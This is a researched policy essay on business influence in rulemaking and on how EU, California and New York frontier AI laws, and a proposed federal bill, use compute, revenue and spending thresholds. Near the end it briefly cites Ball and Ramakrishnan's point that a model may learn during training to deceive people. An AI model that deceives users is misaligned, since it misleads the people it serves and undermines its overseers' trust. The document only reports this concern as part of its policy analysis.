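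Galanter called his essay speculative, and scholars still disagree about it. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs* points to a large body of research in which repeat players do better. *A Classic at 25* argues that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation. Much of the research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations usually have more money as well as more experience. *'To Have and Have Not'*, which draws on historical court records, found that repeat players tended to be wealthier. The distinction between money and experience matters for efforts to make rule-making more equal, because a grant would help a group that lacks money but would not give it years of experience.

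### Procedure as a political choice

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that lawmakers choose agency procedures partly to favour particular interests later. Legislators cannot foresee every decision an agency will make under a law or watch the agency all the time, but they can decide whom it must consult, what evidence it needs and who bears the burden of proof. The agency's later decisions will then tend to suit the groups that backed the law, without Congress having to intervene.

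The tobacco law shows how much the burden of proof can matter. If Congress had placed it on the FDA instead of on e-cigarette makers, the same gaps in the evidence would have helped the newcomers.

*Political Origins of APA*, a history of the 1946 Act, describes it as the start of a body of law that biases policy towards the status quo. Each added step gives opponents of a change another chance to delay it. Which party this favours depends on the rules already in place. Where few rules exist, as with much of AI, slow procedure helps the companies that new rules would bind. Once a strict rule is in force, the same procedure makes it harder for companies to get it repealed.

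Lawmakers may not be able to control precisely whom a procedure favours, though. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Steven Balla examined comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Balla allows that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but the notice-and-comment process did not protect the side Congress had meant to help.

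### Business influence on American rules

The best-known test of business influence is *A Bias Towards Business?* by Yackee and Yackee (2006), which statistically links almost 1,700 comments on rules from 1994 to 2001 to the changes agencies made between the proposed and final rules. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. The abstract gives the sample as "over 30" rules, while Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes it as forty rules that attracted little public attention, issued by four agencies.

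Wagner collects several counts of who takes part.

| Rules studied | Business share | Share of other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Low-profile rules at four agencies | 57% of comments | 22% from non-governmental organisations |
| Hazardous air pollutants (EPA) | 76% of comments | 5% from public-interest representatives, including state and local regulators |
| Hazardous waste (EPA) | Nearly 60% of participants | 4% from environmental groups |

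In the hazardous-waste study, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, businesses took part in 96% of the rulemakings and national environmental groups in 44%.

Wagner blames much of this on what she calls information capture, in which a party gains control of a decision by supplying an excess of costly information. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives but sets no limit on how much anyone may send. A court may also overturn a rule if the agency neglected a serious objection, so companies have reason to raise every objection they can, and the agency has reason to answer each one at length. The air-pollution rules in her data averaged 39 pages, and the proposals raised an average of 27 significant issues each. One EPA rule drew 481 commenters and took up 1,600 hours of staff time in one week.

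Groups with little money then drop out, which leaves fewer people to challenge what remains. Technical rules also bring them little publicity to show their donors. Fewer than 15% of the air-pollution rules got any coverage in a set of more than a hundred major newspapers. Wagner stresses that nobody has to intend any of this, so it differs from the deliberate steering Stigler described.

In preliminary results from a study of air-pollution rules, agencies made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it. The completed study, *Rulemaking in the Shade*, covers ninety rules. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, published in The Regulatory Review, treats the study as evidence of massive bias. The count is suggestive, but an agency that expects industry to push back may propose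 a stricter rule than it wants, then weaken it regardless of the comments.

A count of changes after the proposal also misses whatever happened before it. Wagner quotes a corporate official who spent about nine months preparing a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. He thought the draft had "a tremendous impact". In *Ex Parte*, Susan Webb Yackee argues that early, off-the-record lobbying can put a subject on an agency's agenda or keep it off. If a company gets the proposal it wants, it has no changes to ask for later, so a study of comments will record no influence.

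Companies get further chances to influence rules later in the process. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important draft rules. Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) studied more than 1,500 of these reviews and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The courts offer another chance. According to Coglianese's research, 267 individuals and groups commented on an EPA rule about preserving wood, but only three groups took part in the lawsuit over it. Two environmental organisations that had won concessions in the rulemaking stayed out of the lawsuit, which undid some of those concessions.

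Other evidence makes business look less dominant. Early studies of notice and comment found little sign of disproportionate business influence. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006) found that attention from Congress constrains interest groups' influence, but attention from the president does not. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that historians often credit major policy changes to advocacy groups, even though business groups are far more numerous.

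These findings fit together fairly well if business has its greatest advantage in obscure, technical rules that politicians and reporters ignore. AI policy as a whole gets plenty of attention, but the measurement methods and reporting formats that will put it into practice may get very little.

### Evidence in comments on AI

Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, but his case rests on theory and history. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the comments people send to American agencies. The researchers found 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information, from ten agencies, that led to some government response. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, as well as duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. Businesses sent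 709 of these, or 27%, more than any other type of commenter.

The researchers used a language model to extract each comment's citations. In a check against comments that people had labelled by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form. The researchers then compared comments of the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length |
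|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, mostly to websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal and government sources much more than the firms they often represent did, so a company's best-documented arguments may reach the regulator under a trade association's name.

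Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, of which 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. They claim in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in their results self-citations made up 16% of the research cited by businesses and 40% of that cited by universities. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, which made up 64% of their self-citations.

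Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This counts against the crude view that companies overwhelm regulators with scientific papers. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's argument, which is about sheer volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes most of the differences in volume. A company can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and outsiders find those claims the hardest to check.

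The sample also cannot show who was shut out. Individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments that the researchers removed. Removing them makes sense in a study of citations, but the remaining comments come mainly from people who had the time and skill to write at length. Many of the proceedings have not produced any regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the citations had any effect.

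### Influence outside the comment file

Much lobbying on AI never appears in a public file. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences it in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the industry's social standing, and seven mentioned the media.

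These numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel and don't measure how strong it is. A company could also influence the agenda without changing any particular rule. Still, the channel mentioned most often operates before an agency asks for comments. Tran and colleagues likewise note that industry has an enormous advantage in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress.

### The EU code of practice and technical standards

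The EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to documents that legislators do not write. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can show they meet their duties under the Act. Technical standards are meant to do the same for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts drew up the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. These included model providers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. But the model providers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. This had a practical reason, since a voluntary code achieves little if no provider signs it. It also gave providers bargaining power that the other participants lacked, because only providers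 could threaten to refuse to sign. Despite this access, Meta did refuse.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, prepare the standards in a joint committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The work takes years of meetings. A large company can treat them as part of an engineer's job, while a small charity would have to give up other work to attend.

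Companies may hold a majority of the seats and still disagree with each other. A company that sells an AI model would prefer its customers to do the testing and paperwork, while a company that builds products on the model would prefer the seller to do it. Finding out who gained would require comparing successive drafts to see whose requests survived, and counting seats is a poor substitute.

### When unequal participation biases a rule

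Businesses might dominate a comment file simply because they know the most about the subject. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and plant operators often have both.

Suppose the EPA proposes requiring a monitoring device on all chimneys, and a cement maker proves that the device fails above a certain temperature. This evidence justifies an exemption for chimneys hotter than that. If the agency instead exempts every cement plant, including those with cooler chimneys, the company gets more than its evidence justified. An analyst can look for such gaps by comparing each change with the reason the agency gave for it.

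Another test would compare an agency's responses to the same argument from different senders. If officials accept a point from a large company but reject it from a small one that presents equally good data, the quality of the evidence cannot explain the difference. An agency could also have some staff assess comments with the names removed. Counting how often officials mention a company's comments would not be enough. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups whose requests they then rejected, and Love thinks they do this to protect their rules in court.

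Even an agency that judged every comment on merit could produce a biased rule. Suppose there are ten sound reasons to loosen a proposal and ten equally sound reasons to tighten it. Companies can afford to document nine of the reasons to loosen it, but public interest groups can document only three of the reasons to tighten it. An impartial official who acts on every well-supported point will loosen the rule in nine places and tighten it in three, and each change would pass the tests above. The bias comes from evidence that nobody submitted, so an analyst can find it only by comparing the comment file with an independent review of the subject.

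Gaps like these are a reason to fund the missing side rather than to exclude companies, whose nine points are sound. Wagner suggests appointing advocates for unrepresented interests, and having courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has tested its rule. She would also require participants to filter what they submit. The Regulatory Review's article puts more of the blame on judicial review itself, and points out that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury could act quickly in the 2008 financial crisis because they faced neither mandatory procedures nor the courts. That speed might suit AI regulation, but without a duty to consult or recourse to the courts, small groups would depend entirely on officials choosing to listen, and companies would still have their informal contacts.

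## Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws

Legislators in the EU, California and New York have already decided which developers the main duties in their AI laws cover, while officials and standards committees fill in the details. All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The two American laws also use revenue to decide which developers bear the heavier duties.

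### Whom the three laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has extra duties to assess the risks, reduce them and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The state's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold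 is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two tests, as the final text from the New York State Senate shows.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and others that the European Commission designates | General-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP | As in California |
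| Test for heavier duties | None beyond the model test | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | As in California |
| Duties of all these developers | Assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | Publish a short report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
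| Extra duties of large developers | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Exemptions | Open-source models escape some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk | None for universities | Academic research at New York universities; the state's Empire AI consortium |
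| Start | August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who can change the compute threshold | The Commission | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the regulator |

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million, and it identified large developers by their total spending on compute (A&O Shearman, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), replaced the total-spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

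### Why lawmakers count operations

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Tripling both the parameters and the data takes nine times as much compute, about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American thresholds too.

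Models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) adds that compute is easier to measure than most alternatives. But it describes compute as a proxy for a proxy, because compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Either proxy can fail, since a new training method can produce a capable model with little compute, and a capable model may be fairly safe if its developer controls access to it well.

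Verification is also limited because, as Ansari points out, the EU relies on the compute figures that developers report and has no independent technical means of checking them.

Lawmakers know the measure is crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned from a group of academics, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised the state to plan for changing the metric as well as the threshold value.

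### Compute-efficient developers

Two laboratories could train equally capable models, one using 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the other, with a better method, using 8 × 10^25. The American laws would cover only the less efficient laboratory, although both models could give a terrorist the same help. SB 53's purpose does not require treating the two laboratories differently.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of two models OpenAI released in 2024: o1, which works through a problem before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Models of this kind also do better when they use more computing power to answer, which a training compute threshold does not measure.

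Deciding what lawmakers should measure instead is harder. A law's coverage could depend on a model's tested abilities, but a developer would learn only after training whether the law applied, and could escape it by not looking for dangerous abilities. California tried combining compute and ability in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version also covered any model that its developer could expect to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Bullock and colleagues report that the final version dropped this test after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation.

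The EU combines a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a power for the Commission to designate capable models that fall below it. Efficient developers therefore have a smaller advantage there than in America, but a developer below the threshold cannot be sure that it will stay free of the extra duties.

Developers also have some freedom in how they count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in a run that failed and had to restart. A developer close to the threshold could choose whichever answer kept it below, much as French employers with just over 50 staff declared 49.

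The incentive to stay below the compute threshold is probably weaker than it was in France. A developer with little revenue takes on only light duties when it passes 10^26 FLOP. Publishing a short report adds almost nothing to the cost of training such a model, which Bullock and colleagues put at more than $100 million in 2024. The incentive is stronger for a company with revenue above $500 million and no frontier model yet, because its first one brings all the heavier duties at once.

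There is little evidence yet of actual market effects. California's law has not been in force for long, and New York's does not impose duties on large developers until 2027. The small number of firms also makes effects hard to detect. The French studies could look for bunching among many thousands of firms, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. Two or three models just below 10^26 FLOP could easily be a coincidence.

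### Distilled and fine-tuned models

A developer can avoid much of the cost of training by building on someone else's model. Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a large one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually for a particular task.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". A start-up that adds 10^24 FLOP to another company's 3 × 10^26 model has itself used 1% of the 10^26 threshold, so it probably falls outside the law, though the wording is open to argument. The EU's rules may reach further. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that they could apply to companies that modify a model as well as to its original developer.

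Exempting most fine-tuners is sensible, because a company that teaches a model to answer questions about plumbing adds little danger, and the original developer has already assessed the model. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and that takes far less compute than the original training. A compute threshold treats both kinds of fine-tuning alike.

New York briefly had a rule for distilled models, but the final text of its law omits it. An earlier Senate print of the bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and the version Governor Hochul signed in December covered those with compute costs above $5 million. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, then $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for distilled models was one-twentieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

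This change mainly helps large laboratories, which often sell a small version of their best model. If the small version took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, it probably needs no transparency report of its own. The change did little for small distillers. The December version applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up with one $8 million distilled model was exempt either way.

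### Well-funded laboratories with little revenue

A young AI company can raise billions of dollars from investors before it has much revenue. Under California's revenue test, it can spend $1 billion on a single training run and still have only the light duties. The spending test that New York abandoned would have treated it differently, as these hypothetical companies show.

| Company | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 |
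|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $100 million in revenue and a $1 billion training run above 10^26 FLOP | Light duties | Full duties |
| Software company with $600 million in revenue and a $60 million run above 10^26 FLOP | Full duties | No duties |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and an $8 million distilled model | No duties | No duties |

The light duties are even lighter in practice, because the fines in both final laws apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general cannot use them against a laboratory with $100 million in revenue that fails to report a critical safety incident. Such a laboratory must still follow the California law's whistleblower protections, under which a court may reinstate whistleblowers or protect them in other ways.

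SB 53 requires a state department to check each year that the definition of a large frontier developer covers "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank is well-resourced, whatever it earns, so treating it more lightly serves no purpose stated in the law. New York had already drafted a test that would have avoided this. The lighter treatment is one of the clearer cases of structural bias in these laws, and it favours entrants.

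The revenue test has advantages. Companies already produce audited revenue figures, whereas compute spending depends on how a company prices the chips it owns. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a large technology group from avoiding the threshold by placing its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But the test uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028.

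### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy. Publishing the weights therefore brings the same duties as selling access through a website.

The duties are harder for open-weight developers to meet in one respect, because they cannot recall copies of a model and so have to find any danger before release. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model if it discovers a danger later. A safety framework that relies on monitoring users and responding later is therefore of little use to an open-weight developer. This disadvantage would have mattered much more under the earlier version of New York's bill, which would have forbidden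 large developers to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law requires disclosure instead.

New York's RAISE Act also affects closed and open-weight developers differently because it applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company that sells access to its model could block customers in New York, but an open-weight developer cannot keep a published model out of the state.

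Open-weight developers have less to do in other respects. They see little of what people do with their models, so they will discover fewer incidents to report. One type of reportable incident, unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, can hardly happen once the weights are public. An independent laboratory that gives its models away may also never earn $500 million, whereas one inside a large technology company counts as a large developer from the start.

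The laws therefore burden open release in some ways and favour it in others. The extra work before release probably follows from the risk, since a developer cannot undo a mistake once the weights are published. The lighter incident reporting is harder to defend, because harm from an open model matters just as much when its developer never hears of it. California lets members of the public report incidents too, which partly makes up for missing developer reports.

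### Threshold drift

When negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it was close to the most compute any developer had used to train a model. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute for frontier models has grown since then, while the threshold has stayed the same. This threshold drift is much faster than the drift that inflation causes in a revenue threshold.

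If the compute in the largest models grows by a factor of g every year, a developer that uses 1/m as much as the leader passes any fixed threshold

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

years after the leader does. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year. With g = 4.5, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about a year and a half behind, and one with a hundredth is about three years behind. A fixed threshold therefore delays the duties of smaller developers but does not permanently exempt them, as long as growth continues.

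Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They projected total spending on AI compute, with median growth of 4.1 times a year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

| Training compute | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
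| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

On this forecast, the number of models above the EU threshold would grow more than fivefold, and the number above the American thresholds about fortyfold. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. On the same forecast, raising it would roughly halve the number of models above the EU threshold in 2028, but that number would still be more than twice the number that exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025.

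The number of models that have to comply could be quite different from the forecast. The forecast includes models available only in China, image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose, and models released before the EU's duties began. But it misses obscure models, because it relies on a database of notable ones, and it leaves out modified versions. It also counts models rather than companies, and if twenty developers made all 81, the burden on the market would be much smaller than if each came from a different one.

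Drift also works in the opposite direction, because developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability as training methods improve. If the compute needed halved every year (an invented rate), an ability that took 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, well below the American thresholds. A fixed threshold could thus come to cover more models far from the frontier and miss some as dangerous as the ones it first covered.

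A compute threshold can miss capable models trained with little compute, and it can catch small developers as compute becomes cheaper. SB 1047's drafts show how hard it is to correct both errors. The ability test in the May version would have covered capable models below the threshold. The final version instead excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, which would have protected small developers. SB 53 has neither test. Its revenue tier spares small companies the heavier duties, but the law does not cover capable models below its compute threshold.

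### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Lawmakers could instead define a frontier model relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. Under this threshold, the median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. These are yearly numbers, while the 165 and 81 are running totals, so four years at 15 models a year would add up to 60. The yearly number hardly grows, so a regulator can plan its staffing.

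A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run favours developers just behind the leader. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is above it. If the leader then trains a model with 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27 and the smaller model's developer no longer has duties for it, although the model is exactly as dangerous as before.

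The law should follow the frontier if the main worry is that the newest models have abilities nobody has yet studied. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model appears, except to the extent that defences have improved.

A threshold that depends on competitors' training runs is also hard to apply. A developer starting a long run cannot know how large its competitors' runs will be by the time it finishes, and the leader may keep the size of its run secret. California's law directs the state to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can check. A regulator could meet both aims fairly well by publishing a new fixed threshold every January.

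The laws differ in how easily officials could update the thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, although the Act sets no formula or timetable. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 2027 and annually after that, but the Legislature has to pass them. New York's regulator will include its first recommendations in a report due in 2028. Until lawmakers act on that advice, the American thresholds will stay fixed while the range of developers they cover keeps changing.

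### What disclosure costs and reveals

California's Legislature noted that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had no common norms for transparency, and that outsiders knew too little about matters such as how developers acquire data and test models before release. These findings can both be true, because the leading developers commonly published frameworks but varied in how much they revealed.

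Much of the fixed cost of compliance is money the leading developers were already spending. A developer that publishes a "system card", a document describing a model and its tests, can put the required information in it. A newly covered company has to write its first framework, set up risk assessments and give staff a way to report dangers anonymously.

The revenue test keeps this cost small relative to revenue, though. If the heavier duties cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), they take at most 0.4% of revenue from a company that has just become large and 0.01% from one with revenue of $20 billion. That difference is small compared with the 20% that a company with revenue of $10 million would pay if it had the same duties. In this respect, the two-tier design largely solves the problem that flat duties create.

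Some smaller biases remain in how the laws treat large developers of different sizes. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. New York requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the regulator's costs, but the provision does not state what the shares are proportional to. If five developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million regardless of size. Shares based on revenue would avoid this.

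New York also requires privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more, including owners from the previous five years, while publicly traded developers must name only owners of 50% or more. The difference may be reasonable, because American securities law already requires large shareholders of public companies to identify themselves.

A less obvious bias comes from letting each developer write its own framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including testing, cybersecurity and outside assessment, and the state can fine it for breaking the promises it makes there. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test before every release, so the law may favour vague frameworks over ambitious ones. New York's law requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which could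 reduce this advantage if the regulator enforces it.

Rivals probably learn little of value from these disclosures. The basic report lists a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, most of which any customer can see. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, which could reveal something about a model's abilities or how the developer tests it. They may remove trade secrets if they explain what kind of information they removed and why. Neither state requires developers to publish their training data or the model's design, and reports of incidents and internal risks stay confidential.

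Publication can help entrants, who can study the leaders' frameworks before writing their own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's approach, in which developers disclose similar information directly to regulators. The EU's approach protects secrets better, but newcomers cannot learn from the disclosures and customers cannot use them to compare developers.

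### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company, rather than the model, to decide when a law applies. Regulators can approve each drug because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a leading AI developer is more like the bank, because its models keep changing and a weakness in one system can spread to others.

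Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A spy might steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee might sabotage an AI company's safety systems. A hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little compute to train. A law that regulates each model separately could miss all of these.

One illustrative proposal would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Its proponents expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. It would cover a well-funded laboratory whose revenue is too low to meet California's test, while exempting most start-ups.

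One objection is that companies would divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their reply is persuasive, and SB 53's rule on affiliates shows that a legislature can write the principle into a statutory definition.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier. They accept that regulating only the leaders would then be inadequate, but still think it would be necessary because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. If dangerous abilities did spread this way, their test would favour frugal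 developers even more than a compute threshold does, since a company that built a dangerous model for $50 million would be far below $1 billion.

Spending can also be hard to count. Their sample definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that reason roughly as well as people do. Companies could argue over which engineers and experiments that includes, much as they could argue over whether to count failed training runs. At first, few companies would be close enough to $1 billion for this to matter, but the same is true of compute thresholds.

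The American laws already partly regulate the company rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible intermediate step in which a model's compute triggers the law but the duties apply to the whole company. SB 53, signed less than three months after their paper, works much like this. A large developer must explain how it governs itself, protects unreleased weights and manages the internal use of its models. But it must still publish a report for every new or "substantially modified" model, which again raises the question of when a modified model is new. The law largely lets each developer decide this in its framework.

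The computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to compute thresholds for a different reason: he says computing power that seems enormous today soon becomes ordinary. He criticised the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, arguing that small companies without compliance departments would come to cross it and that reporting duties tend to grow heavier over time. He would rather regulate harmful applications of AI than the underlying technology.

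Kumar and Manning's forecast supports the first part of his argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan share his worry about drift but not his remedy, because rules on how AI is used can burden many more people. They point to HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions on jobs, loans or insurance. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They add that a user can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

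California's two tiers address Ng's concern about small companies better than a single threshold would, as long as the lower tier's duties stay light. His prediction that duties will grow is harder to judge, because New York softened its law before it took effect, but California's Legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may need "additional legislation" in future.

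## Proposals to license and verify frontier AI developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Such a licence would have worked rather like the FDA's review of e-cigarettes, with no release before approval. The most developed federal bill of 2026 would instead license the organisations that inspect developers, and developers could release a model without anyone's approval.

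Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

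| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
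| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both money tests, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below.

California's law favours well-funded laboratories with little revenue, and the bill's spending test corrects much of this. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and a $1 billion training run would count as large under the bill. But one that has spent $20 billion and not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier. The bill's purpose does not require this, and Congress could avoid it by dropping the revenue test.

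The sponsors' June discussion draft applied the verifier duty to smaller developers than the July bill does. It required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to use a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill's threshold of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.67 billion a year. A developer with steady revenue of $1 billion a year would therefore have needed a licensed auditor under the draft, but needs only an ordinary one under the bill.

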